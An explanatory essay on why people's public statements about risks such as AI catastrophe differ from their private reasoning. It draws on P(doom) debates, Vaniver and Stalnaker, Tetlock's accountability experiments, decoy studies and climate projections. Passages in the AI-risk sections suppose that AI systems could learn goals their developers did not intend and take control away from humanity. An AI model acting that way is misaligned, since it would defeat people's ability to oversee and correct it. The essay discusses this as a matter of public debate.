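# Public positions and private reasoning about risk: how social context shapes what people say

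## Public positions and private reasoning

What people say about a risk depends partly on who is listening. A public position is a view that a person states and defends to others in a form they can justify. Private reasoning means the considerations that produce the person's expectations, including hunches they could not explain. The two mostly match on uncontroversial subjects but can differ on contested risks, such as pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). This difference matters because governments and voters rely on what specialists tell them about dangers that outsiders cannot easily judge.

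An AI researcher who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% may answer differently depending on who asks. Over dinner, the researcher tells a friend "maybe one in five", adds that the figure was lower last year, and admits that much of it is a feeling that came from watching AI systems improve. When a journalist asks the same question, the researcher pictures the headline and answers that experts disagree and that the risk deserves more study. A legislator would want to know the basis for any number, so the researcher gives none and talks about AI-assisted hacking, where there are cases to cite. All three answers may be true, but the legislator has heard nothing to suggest 20%, and the journalist's readers cannot tell whether the researcher's estimate is 1% or 50%.

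### Existential risk and P(doom)

"Catastrophe" in that example means an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Extinction qualifies, and so could a permanent loss of control to AI systems that left people alive. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, on Bostrom's account, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

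P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online discussions of AI safety. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King pointed out that the number may cover the next ten years or the next two hundred, and may or may not assume that someone first builds AI far more capable than people. A reader of the essay replied with an imaginary conversation. Alice gives a P(doom) of 90%, meaning that AI will probably take control away from humanity. Bob agrees that this will probably happen and considers it an acceptable tradeoff, but he takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he answers 5%. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in control.

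Real forecasters also give more than one estimate. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike the single number because a high figure can mean either that nothing can prevent disaster or that people could prevent it but won't, which are very different messages. Christiano could truthfully give a journalist either of his figures. Two different numbers from one person are therefore weak evidence of a gap between public and private views unless the person was clearly answering the same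 question both times.

### Beliefs for justifying and beliefs for predicting

Even when the question is clear, the researcher may be unable to say where the 20% comes from. Vaniver's *Public Positions and Private Guts* (2018) models this situation. Vaniver, who writes on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, took the idea from talks by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on thinking and decision-making.

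In this model, a public position is a belief that a speaker can pass on in small steps, each of which listeners can check against what they already accept. People shape such beliefs so that they can justify and present them. "Private guts" are the actual causes of a belief, or the gut feeling in which those causes show up, and people use them to predict the world and get results in it. By "private", Vaniver meant that these beliefs are opaque, though their holder may be quite willing to share them. For instance, Vaniver finds the smell of oranges highly unpleasant and can easily say so, but no argument will make someone else feel the same dislike.

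Most of the explanation rests on two examples, a startup founder and a PhD student. The founder strongly expects an idea to work but cannot prove it to anyone. Vaniver remarked that if a proof were available, some established company would probably be running the business already. The founder's confidence comes from combining many small observations, much as an image-recognition program labels a picture "cat" after a great many calculations, none of which would count as a reason in conversation. The PhD student has the opposite problem. The student has an airtight argument for getting the degree and has gone through it with other people, but it moves no one, including the student, who mysteriously never works on the dissertation. The real cause of the plan may be that the student's family respected education and the student dreads being a quitter.

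Vaniver's post offers a typology with illustrations, not measurements. Its boldest claim is that reasoning correctly about existential risk is nearly impossible without relying on private guts, because some questions have to be answered before the evidence is in. For example, a person deciding whether to take a drug that might extend life cannot wait a lifetime for the trial to finish. That much seems right, but Vaniver also says that experience trains the gut, and that a mathematician's hunches deserve trust because they have come to line up with the mathematics. Nobody has had that sort of practice with human extinction. The researcher's 20% may mix well-trained intuitions about how software fails with untrained ones about how civilisations end. It could therefore be less accurate than the cautious statement to the journalist, even though it is what the researcher really expects.

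When Vaniver gave a talk on the model in June 2020, a listener asked how it related to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's split between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Vaniver answered that the two distinctions only partly match. Slow deliberation can belong on the private side if its purpose is not to justify anything, and holding a public position takes a quick, intuitive sense of what everyone present takes for granted, what will get the speaker attacked, and what the speaker will have to justify. The researcher who pictures a headline before answering is using that sense. The 2018 post had dealt mainly with what is hard to explain, and in the talk Vaniver added that listeners can punish the speaker.

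### Hard to explain, or costly to say

In 2022 Eli Tyre also distinguished public from private beliefs, but by what the speaker expects of the listener. Someone who states a public belief implies that any sensible person who examined the evidence would agree, and ought to defend it against those who don't. A private belief is the speaker's own reading of the evidence, which the speaker doesn't ask anyone else to share. Private beliefs in this sense can therefore be said aloud, as the researcher's answer to the friend shows. Tyre worried that people who feel entitled only to opinions they could defend in public will stop following some lines of thought altogether, just as people are less truthful in a diary they expect others to read. But Tyre also held that anyone who wants to influence what other people do has to offer reasons those people can criticise, so the 20% hunch alone would not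 entitle the researcher to ask the legislator for a law.

Several commenters liked the distinction but objected to the wording. A belief may stay unspoken because its holder can't explain it, or because its holder can explain it but expects to lose friends or a livelihood by doing so. The commenters argued that if "private" covers both cases, people will start to assume that any belief someone won't state in public is a vague hunch. Tyre agreed that this would be a mistake and suggested "personal" instead, but preferred that speakers say outright that they believe something and haven't made the case well enough for others to believe it too.

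Another commenter noted that some people already use "public" and "private" for a third contrast, between the impression a person forms independently and the view they reach after giving weight to everyone else's. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, put the existential threat from AI above 50% on his own estimate, but gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure once he took other people's opinions into account. Someone who respects colleagues who disagree may sincerely hold the lower figure, so quoting it is not necessarily a retreat, but Hinton's listeners need to know which of the two he is giving.

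The objection about punished beliefs matters to anyone trying to find out what people think. An anonymous survey can reveal beliefs that people are afraid to voice, because anonymity reduces the risk of voicing them. It does little for the founder, whose reasons take patient questioning to draw out and may never be fully stated. Often both obstacles are present. The researcher may be unable to fully explain the 20% and may also expect ridicule for saying it, and an observer can't tell from the researcher's silence which obstacle caused it.

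### The forms a gap can take

Silence is the simplest way for public positions to differ from private reasoning. The essay *Public intellectuals need to say what they actually believe* opens with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote of her early Covid-19 coverage that she deeply regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family. The essay also cites a 2022 interview with the philosopher William MacAskill about *Doing Good Better*, his introduction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. MacAskill said that a book fully representing his and his colleagues' thinking would have been broader, and that he had wanted to include more about animals, but the publishers were afraid of making it too weird. In that case, the pressure came from an intermediary guessing how the audience would react.

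People can also argue for a conclusion they sincerely hold by giving reasons other than the ones that convinced them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, described doing this in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had entered the field to defend open-source AI because he feared that a few AI companies would otherwise become too powerful, but in his public writing he talked more about innovation and the spread of the technology. He said those points were also true, but that he was choosing arguments for the "locally optimal discursive environment", meaning what made sense to people at the time. Readers can judge the innovation argument on its merits without knowing this, but they can't tell from it what would change Ball's mind. He might well keep supporting open-source AI even if evidence showed that it slows innovation.

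It is harder to prove that people soften their wording in public. In 2017, 80,000 Hours published an estimate of between 1% and 10% for the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* compared this with their own guess from September 2017, which drew on private correspondence with researchers. The commenter had guessed that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved safety problems above 10%. The contrast is only suggestive, because the second figure is one person's estimate of what others would say, it has no hundred-year limit, and the staff of 80,000 Hours may have been less worried than the specialists.

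If the researcher told the legislator "under 1%", that would be an outright false statement. This resembles preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating under social pressure a preference other than one's own. People can also exaggerate the risk. King observed that some people use a high P(doom) to signal that they belong to the group that worries about AI, and someone among them who privately thinks 2% has a motive to say 20%. King labelled the whole essay speculation, so it doesn't show how many people give in to this pressure.

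In the last form, a person professes a view, perhaps with complete sincerity, but the view does not guide what they do. The person need not lie or leave anything out. The PhD student is the standard example, and Vaniver said that the idea originally came from people who took AI safety seriously in their speech but not in their actions. Inaction alone does not show whether the belief is real, because people may also fail to act for innocent reasons, such as seeing nothing useful to do.

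### Why a gap is not always a lie

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Of the forms above, only the false statement clearly fits. *Public intellectuals need to say what they actually believe* acknowledges that Piper, MacAskill and Ball told no lies, but proposes a stricter test based on what a reasonable reader would conclude about the world and about the writer's own beliefs. If the writer could have foreseen that the reader would come away with a false idea of either, the text is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. By this standard, the researcher misleads the legislator, who will probably infer that hacking is the main worry.

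Some gaps pass even the stricter test. Speakers deceive nobody if they say openly that they can't put a hunch into words, or that they apply different standards to different uses of a belief. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he would bet in financial markets on his picture of the future, but that being 60 or 70% confident is not enough for recommending policies that affect many people, partly because he distrusts his own intuitions. That is a reason not to base laws on a forecast, but a weaker reason to leave the forecast out, since a writer can mark a claim as speculation in half a sentence. The researcher could likewise tell the legislator, "My own guess is one in five, I can't fully defend it, and here is the part that I can document."

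Several social pressures discourage people from saying what they privately think about risk. What listeners already accept limits how much a speaker can get across. People who expect to have to justify a view may give a different one, and people who fear attack withhold or alter their views. A whole group can also stay quiet about something most of its members believe because they misjudge what the others think.

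## How shared context limits what a speaker can say

Even a speaker with nothing to fear can only build on what listeners already accept. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the best-known model of how this works, and Vaniver based the idea of a public position on it.

### Common ground

Stalnaker's model starts from what everyone in a conversation takes for granted, which he calls the common ground. In its simplest form, the common ground is the set of all possible worlds (complete ways things might be) that fit what the group takes for granted, so it shrinks as people settle more questions. Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* describes an assertion as a proposal to exclude the worlds in which the asserted claim is false. Those worlds drop out unless someone objects, in which case they stay in and the speaker has to argue for the claim or let it go.

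Suppose a group is discussing AI and there are three possible worlds. In world A, nobody builds human-level AI within ten years. In world B, somebody does and people stay in control, and in world C, somebody does and people lose control. The group has never taken C seriously, so it considers only A and B. If the AI researcher from the earlier example says that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and the group accepts this, A drops out and B remains. But if the researcher says instead that people will lose control, the claim is false in both A and B, so accepting it would leave no worlds. *Stalnaker on Assertion*, a teaching handout by Sider, lists one of Stalnaker's rules as being that an assertion should be true in some of the worlds under consideration and false in others. The researcher's claim breaks this rule unless the group is first persuaded to consider C.

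A set of worlds does not fully describe common ground, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now know this, but neither knows that the other does. If Betty had sent one message to both, her visit would have been common ground. The same set of worlds could describe both cases, so the difference must lie in what each man believes the other knows.

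Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines a claim as common ground if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. If ten researchers each privately worry about extinction, their worry is not yet common ground, so the first one to bring it up at a meeting has to present it as news.

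People can accept a claim in conversation without believing it. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he lets the mistake pass because the drink doesn't matter. A person at a meeting about AI policy may likewise leave a colleague's forecast unchallenged to get to the next item, so silence is poor evidence of agreement.

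### What listeners let through

Speakers can also add information to the common ground without asserting it. When Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting because she is collecting her sister from the airport, Bob learns that she has a sister, although she spoke as if he already knew. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation. If a remark needs a presupposition to make sense, the presupposition becomes part of the common ground as soon as someone makes the remark, unless someone objects.

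Accommodation can help either side of an argument about risk. "Who will check the work when AI systems run the laboratories?" presupposes that they will, and "Why does the extinction hype get so much attention?" presupposes that the concern is hype. Lewis observed that a debater tries to get an opponent to presuppose parts of the debater's own case.

However, listeners won't accept everything a speaker takes for granted. Bob accepts that Alice has a sister because Alice obviously knows whether she has one, and nobody has that kind of authority about the future of humanity. The new information also has to be minor. In an example Stalnaker borrowed from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are about to move to Seattle. Her father didn't know she had a fiancé, and will probably want to discuss the engagement first. A speaker who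 mentions human extinction in passing can expect a similar interruption.

Possibilities are easier to introduce than to dismiss. Lewis imagined an elected official who says he must either destroy some evidence or claim that he acted to stop Communism. Lewis replies that the official could put the public interest first for once. The official had been ignoring that option, but once Lewis mentions it, he can't truthfully say he has no other choice. In the same way, once someone has said that AI might kill everyone, "that can't happen" sounds careless. This helps the person raising the alarm, but getting people to consider a possibility doesn't show that it is likely. Lewis saw no reason to think a view that takes in more possibilities is truer just because it is hard to reverse.

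### One argument, three audiences

Stalnaker's model assumes that people see every consequence of what they accept. Real people don't, so Vaniver's extension treats drawing a conclusion as a separate step in the conversation. Each step should either follow from the shared context or be unsurprising. For example, listeners couldn't deduce that Vaniver was wearing brown socks, but they wouldn't question it. If a step is too long or conflicts with what listeners believe, they should "beep", and the speaker should go back and justify it.

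The case for existential risk from AI takes several such steps. MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours a short spoken version in August 2022, which can be laid out as five premises:

1. People will build AI that can do a very wide range of tasks and acts in the world much as a person does.
2. This AI will take over research and development, so technology will advance much faster.
3. AI systems will then go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it, perhaps quickly.
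4. Systems that much smarter than people will end up controlling the future.
5. What those systems care about may be alien to people and have no moral value.

If all five premises hold, the result could be an existential catastrophe. In this example, the researcher has two minutes with each of three audiences, which is about 300 words of speech and enough to defend one premise properly. Real audiences disagree among themselves, so each audience here represents one plausible kind of listener.

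A machine-learning audience might accept the first two premises but dispute the third. They could raise an objection like the one Dean Ball gave 80,000 Hours. Ball expected AI to speed up AI research, but he thought that a shortage of computing power would limit the gains for at least five years and that the easiest improvements had probably already been made. The researcher could answer, "Suppose you're right about the chips, and progress only triples. A safety team that needs three years to understand a new kind of system would then have one year." That is a reasonable answer, but it takes up most of the two minutes, so the audience hears almost nothing about control or values.

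The legislator might accept that AI is improving quickly but not accept the fourth premise, because voting for a law against machine takeover could invite ridicule. The researcher could begin with criminals using AI to make a pathogen, then ask for a law requiring companies to publish how they test for dangerous abilities, including the ability to escape human control. The legislator may then support a useful law without accepting the fourth premise. Ball similarly said that people who believe only in catastrophic misuse still need many of the same precautions as people who fear rogue AI.

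A general reader may have seen the first four premises in a film. MacAskill said that many researchers dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*, but that people who worry about AI should openly accept it. The film gives the researcher some common ground with the reader, but it also suggests that the machines would have to hate people, so the reader stops at the fifth premise and asks why a program would hate anyone. The researcher could say, "It wouldn't need to. Developers reward an AI for results rather than writing out its goals line by line, and it can learn to pursue something they didn't intend." That answer leaves the researcher no time to explain why anyone should expect the first four premises to come true.

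If the three audiences compared what they had heard, they might think the researcher had three separate worries. None of them would have heard the whole argument or the researcher's estimate of 20%.

The estimate is also hard to convey because the researcher thinks in probabilities, while listeners in Stalnaker's model either accept a claim or don't. If the researcher gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A listener who agreed that each premise was probably true may be surprised that the combined chance is so low. If each premise gets about 72%, the combined chance is about 20%. When every premise is uncertain, the conclusion is less trustworthy than any one of them. In mathematical proofs, by contrast, small, careful steps can lead to a bizarre conclusion that is as trustworthy as the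 premises, as Vaniver pointed out.

### Arguing from what the audience accepts

A speaker whose listeners reject a premise can use a different argument for the same conclusion. Ball, for example, publicly defended open-source AI on grounds of innovation, although he was more concerned about power. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem for everyone else. He compared this with South Korea, where by his rough figures 30 families own the companies that produce 60% of the economy. He thought no company would gain that much control if many people could build and run powerful AI.

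The argument a speaker chooses affects which compromises people look for. Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that terrorists could use open models to make biological weapons, and suggested a partial solution. A developer would train a large model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses, then train a smaller model to imitate it. Because the large model never answers those questions, the smaller one should learn little about the subject, and the developer could release the smaller model openly. Ball wasn't sure such methods work at scale. But someone worried about concentrated power has a strong reason to find out, since the public would still get capable AI, while someone who has heard only the innovation argument will mostly ask whether the extra training slows developers down.

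MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* is a less clear example. He told 80,000 Hours that in 2014 he would have put global health, animal welfare and existential risk on an even footing. The book has little material on animals because the publishers feared seeming too weird. MacAskill's reasons for not covering existential risk more were mostly editorial. He didn't want the book to become too diffuse, and it wasn't clear what to tell readers to do. His own views were also still changing. When the philosopher Toby Ord first described existential risk to him in 2009, MacAskill thought the idea was "crackpot", and he didn't decide to concentrate on such issues until 2017.

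By 2022 MacAskill was arguing publicly that the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. He was less willing to publicly defend the stronger claim that it is the most important one, because he was less confident of it and thought the difference hardly mattered in practice while society spent perhaps 0.1% of its resources on future generations. A speaker who chooses the weaker claim for these reasons hides little, especially if they explain the choice, as MacAskill did.

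Familiar arguments can also lead listeners to a different conclusion than the speaker intended. In the same interview, Wiblin praised *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book by the judge Richard Posner, for making a boring, common-sense case that humanity neglects large disasters. He wondered whether work on existential risk would have progressed faster in that style. MacAskill agreed that the early discussions had seemed needlessly fringe, but pointed out that Posner discounted the value of the future by about 2% a year. At that rate, a life 300 years from now counts for about 0.2% of a life today, so extinction is not much worse than a disaster that kills most people and allows a recovery. Readers could therefore accept Posner's whole case without seeing any special reason to prevent extinction.

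### The Overton window

The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies or opinions that people can voice at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. It differs from common ground because it can contain views that contradict each other. "Raise taxes" and "cut taxes" are both inside the window, but neither is common ground in a parliament. The window also applies to a whole public and usually moves over months or years, whereas two people can change their common ground with one sentence. A high chance of extinction may be common ground at lunch in an AI safety group even while it is outside the window for a politician.

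A speaker can explain a premise that listeners lack, but explanation may not help when a view is outside the window, because listeners may understand it and still dismiss it. SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of powerful AI models, included a requirement for a way to shut a model down. Ball told 80,000 Hours that many opponents attacked this "kill switch" as science fiction. He had never been especially critical of it, but he thought that putting even a hint of rogue AI into a law makes people defensive, and that drafters can leave it out and still get most of what they want. Advocates disagree about whether leaving it out is worthwhile.

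The window's edges can be hard to locate. Ball favoured regular talks between the American and Chinese governments about AI capabilities, and he guessed that this idea was slightly outside the window, though less so than some people think. If he was right, some people were keeping quiet about an idea they could safely have raised.

### Hunches that nobody can check

Vaniver argued that people can hardly reason about existential risk without relying on hunches. An obvious reply is that claims nobody can check deserve less weight, and Ball's higher standard for policy advice is one version of that reply.

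The best support for Vaniver's argument is that hunches help people decide what to examine. Vaniver compared a mathematician with a simple theorem-proving program that combines axioms in every permitted way. Each of the program's steps is justified, but nearly all are irrelevant. The mathematician has a vague sense of what the proof will look like and can correct the details later. The five premises about AI must have started similarly, since nothing in an ordinary conversation would lead people to pick out those five. Scientists also take hypotheses from anywhere, including dreams, because experiments test them afterwards.

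No experiment can test a claim about extinction in that way, and the track record of informal guesses is mixed. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that in 2009 people had identified the biggest risks almost entirely by armchair reasoning. AI and engineered pathogens were still high on the list in 2022, but nanotechnology had dropped off it. The overlap is only weak evidence that the guesses were good, because it compares early opinions with later ones, sometimes from the same people. MacAskill's own hunches could be far off. He might have expected Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to sell one or two thousand copies, but it sold 200,000.

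The reply is therefore right that a bare hunch deserves less confidence, particularly when someone wants other people to act on it. Vaniver noted that a small start-up can run on trust in each other's instincts, while a large organisation needs a plan that many people could reconstruct for themselves. A government is much more like the large organisation. But hunches still deserve some weight, because a legislator who ignores every uncheckable claim about AI will act as if the risk were close to zero, which is also an uncheckable estimate.

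Listeners can often check part of a hunch. Vaniver described a technique called double crux, in which each person names a claim that, if false, would change their mind. The listener has to understand the claim but needn't accept it as a reason for anything. The researcher could tell the legislator, "I say one in five mainly because I expect AI to speed up AI research a great deal. If that hasn't happened in three years, I'll go down to one in twenty." The legislator still can't check the one-in-five estimate, but can ask for measurements of research speed and invite the researcher back in three years.

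## What people say when they expect to justify it

A legislator who asks the researcher to come back with measurements makes the researcher accountable. In psychology, accountability means people's expectation that they may have to justify their views to others. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist later well known for his research on forecasting, began studying accountability in experiments in the early 1980s. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, he started from the assumption that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to.

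### Known and unknown audiences

In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock asked people for their thoughts and opinions on controversial issues. Some expected to stay anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose politics they didn't know. People who knew the listener's politics moved their opinions towards the listener's, while those who expected a listener with unknown politics thought about the issues in more complex ways.

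Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, repeated this with 325 participants and also looked at what happens after people commit themselves to a position. The issues were affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. In half of the conditions, participants listed their thoughts on each issue before rating the policy, and in the other half they rated the policy first.

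The opinion and complexity scores below both run from 1 to 7, and higher opinion scores are more liberal. On complexity, a person who saw only one side of the death penalty scored 1, one who saw two sides without connecting them scored 3, and one who weighed them against each other scored 5.

| Expected listener | Opinion (thoughts first) | Opinion (rating first) | Complexity (thoughts first) | Complexity (rating first) |
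|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who listed their thoughts before rating the policies shifted their opinions toward those of the listener they expected, whether liberal or conservative. Tetlock and colleagues had expected this shift whichever task came first, because agreeing with a listener takes little effort. But people who rated the policies first hardly shifted. The shift seems to need some preparation, so a witness who spends a week preparing for a hearing might shift more than one who answers a reporter on the phone.

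Preparing to justify their opinions also changed the thoughts people listed privately. Participants believed that these lists would stay confidential and that only their ratings would go to the other person. Yet people expecting a conservative listed nearly twice as many conservative thoughts as people expecting a liberal (0.93 against 0.49 on average). When the psychologists controlled statistically for these thoughts, the shift in opinions shrank but didn't disappear. Some people had apparently persuaded themselves part of the way towards the listener's view, and some of the shift was probably just people adjusting their answers to suit the listener. Because preparing a public view can also change the private one, there may be no fixed private view for an observer to find.

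Expecting to justify their views to an unknown listener made people more thoughtful only if they hadn't yet committed themselves by rating the policies. If they had, accountability made their thinking simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right. People who had rated the policies but expected to stay anonymous showed no such change. The improvement before commitment was modest, since an average of 2.05 is still well short of the score for seeing two sides of an issue.

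### When accountability improves judgment

Timing also mattered in another Tetlock experiment, reported in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983). Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Normally, the same evidence influenced them more when it came early than when it came late. This bias disappeared among people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. It persisted among people who found out only afterwards, presumably because they had already read the later evidence carelessly.

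In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large and seemingly contradictory literature on the subject. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached their judgment than in the judgment itself. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

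Accountability also has no effect on errors that come purely from not knowing a formal rule, as Lerner and Tetlock found. A researcher who has never learned to multiply the probabilities of successive premises won't work out how to do it just because they expect to be questioned at a hearing.

A legislative hearing on AI meets few of the conditions. The researcher has probably published an opinion already, can look up what each legislator has said, and knows that some of them want a particular answer. Professional settings may not be much better. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment in which advertising-agency staff simulated a meeting about an advertisement, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it wasn't the most accurate. In a chapter on intelligence analysts for the National Academies, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers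 noted that an employer can choose who reviews an analyst's work, whether the analyst knows the reviewer's opinion, and whether the reviewer tolerates dissent. Each choice can change what analysts say or how they think.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Someone who doesn't know what listeners want can still look for an option with a good reason behind it. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) tested this by asking 372 students to choose between products. He promised some students confidentiality. He told the others that their class would receive a booklet listing everyone's choices by name and might ask them to justify theirs.

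One choice was between a six-pack of beer that cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and another that cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Neither is plainly better. Simonson gave some students a third option, called a decoy, which also had a rating of 75 but cost $3.10. Nobody has a good reason to buy the decoy, but it gives students an argument for the $2.80 beer, which has the same rating and costs less. Other students saw a decoy that made the $1.90 beer look good instead.

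Among students who expected their choices to stay confidential, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57% when the decoy favoured its rival. Among those who thought they might have to justify their choice, the figures were 87% and 53%. The decoy therefore shifted the beer's share by 10 percentage points in the first group and 34 in the second. Across the two beers and a similar pair of cars, expecting to justify a choice increased the decoy's influence by 17 percentage points on average.

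Simonson also expected these students to favour the middle option, since it seems a safe choice when other people's tastes are unknown. Options were more popular when they were in the middle, by 17.5 points on average, but expecting to justify the choice made almost no difference to this effect. It had made a difference in a smaller pilot study. The evidence better supports the idea that accountable people want an argument nobody can dispute than the idea that they choose a compromise.

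An argument that satisfies other people may not satisfy the person making it. In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013), 242 students chose a job for themselves or a candidate for a company. With no special instructions, 68% picked the option that the decoy favoured. That share was 76% among students told they would have to explain their choice, which was not a statistically significant increase, and 41% among students first reminded that they might regret their choice. Connolly and colleagues suggest that the reminder made students justify the choice to themselves, and that they then found the decoy argument weak. Only about half of the students in the accountable group expected to explain themselves, so the experiment may understate the effect of accountability.

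A researcher who talks to a legislator about AI-assisted hacking is choosing a topic they can argue for strongly, because there are cases to cite. Those cases show that hacking is a real danger, but not that it is a bigger danger than losing control of AI, and the researcher may not think it is.

### A reason to point to

Speakers can also protect themselves by showing where a view came from. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps on two subjects where people's opinions can make them look prejudiced.

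In October 2021, economists recruited 1,122 Democrats and independents who used Twitter. Everyone read a *Washington Post* article in which a Princeton professor argued that cutting police budgets would probably increase violence. Participants could then join a campaign against the movement to defund the police. The 523 who joined and stayed in the study saw the article again and then decided whether to let the economists schedule a tweet from their account saying that they had joined.

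The tweet came in two versions that differed by one word. In one, the person said they had seen the professor's article *before* joining the campaign, and in the other they said *after*. Both were true, since everyone had seen it twice. But only the "before" version let followers suppose that the article had changed the person's mind, an excuse the economists call social cover. Both versions linked to the article, and all the participants had read it, so a difference in posting could not arise because some had found better evidence.

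The economists repeated the experiment a year later with another 535 people. They also ran a version with Republicans and independents, who watched a clip of Fox News host Tucker Carlson on crime by illegal immigrants and could join a campaign to immediately deport all illegal Mexican immigrants. The economists never posted any tweets. They had told participants they would do so once they had surveyed people in every US county, and they deliberately recruited too few to cover every county.

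To measure punishment, the researchers showed the tweets to two further groups of Democrats and independents, each of more than a thousand people. Every reader saw a tweet that an earlier participant had agreed to post, and could deny that participant a $1 bonus. Readers also guessed whether the participant had approved a donation to a charity that a prejudiced person would be unlikely to support. For the police tweet, the charity was the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and for the deportation tweet, a fund for children at the Mexican border.

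| | Police: "after" | Police: "before" | Deportation: "after" | Deportation: "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to post the tweet | 55% | 66% | 47% | 64% |
| Readers who guessed that the poster donated | 27% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Readers who denied the bonus | 47% | 40% | 80% | 74% |

Having cover therefore made people more willing to speak and reduced the punishment when they did. The wording alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the choice of word made no significant difference when the economists tried the same two versions with campaigns few people would be ashamed to support, to save the Amazon rainforest and to abolish daylight saving time. Participants also expected the two police tweets to persuade about the same share of their followers.

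Even with cover, three-quarters of readers still punished the deportation tweet. Cover may also work less well without a respectable source. When the economists removed the mentions of a Princeton professor and of scientific evidence from the police tweet, cover reduced punishment by only 2 points, rather than 7, though the samples were too small to show that the missing credentials caused the difference. The punishment was also only a dollar withheld by a stranger, which is much milder than losing a job or a friend.

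In the economists' model, which treats punishment as a deterrent to speaking, cover works by making it harder for the audience to tell why someone holds a view. More people speak, but each statement reveals less about the speaker. Something similar could happen with AI risk. A researcher who has worried for years might wait for a famous colleague to issue a warning, then say the warning was what persuaded them. Someone who has always doubted the danger but belongs to a very worried group might likewise wait for a reassuring study. In both cases, listeners could mistake an old opinion for a new one and think the evidence had just changed many minds.

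### Least drama in climate science

Scientists are accountable mainly to other scientists, who tend to distrust dramatic claims. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013) that this leads climate scientists to err "on the side of least drama". They wrote that climate scientists' mistakes more often understated climate change than exaggerated it, although critics had often accused them of alarmism. They suggested that norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation were part of the reason.

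Brysse and colleagues drew much of their evidence from comparing old projections with later measurements. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a best estimate that implied a sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year. Satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The researchers also discussed the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but these figures left out any future rapid changes in ice flow because the report's authors didn't think the science could support a number. The report mentioned the omission, but a hurried reader could still have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

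Temperature records suggest that the pattern is less general. The IPCC's 2013 report found that 111 of 114 model runs had overestimated warming between 1998 and 2012. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did when the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. They found that the projections did not consistently overestimate or underestimate warming. Brysse and colleagues had already acknowledged some overestimates, so the later work mostly limits how widely their argument applies.

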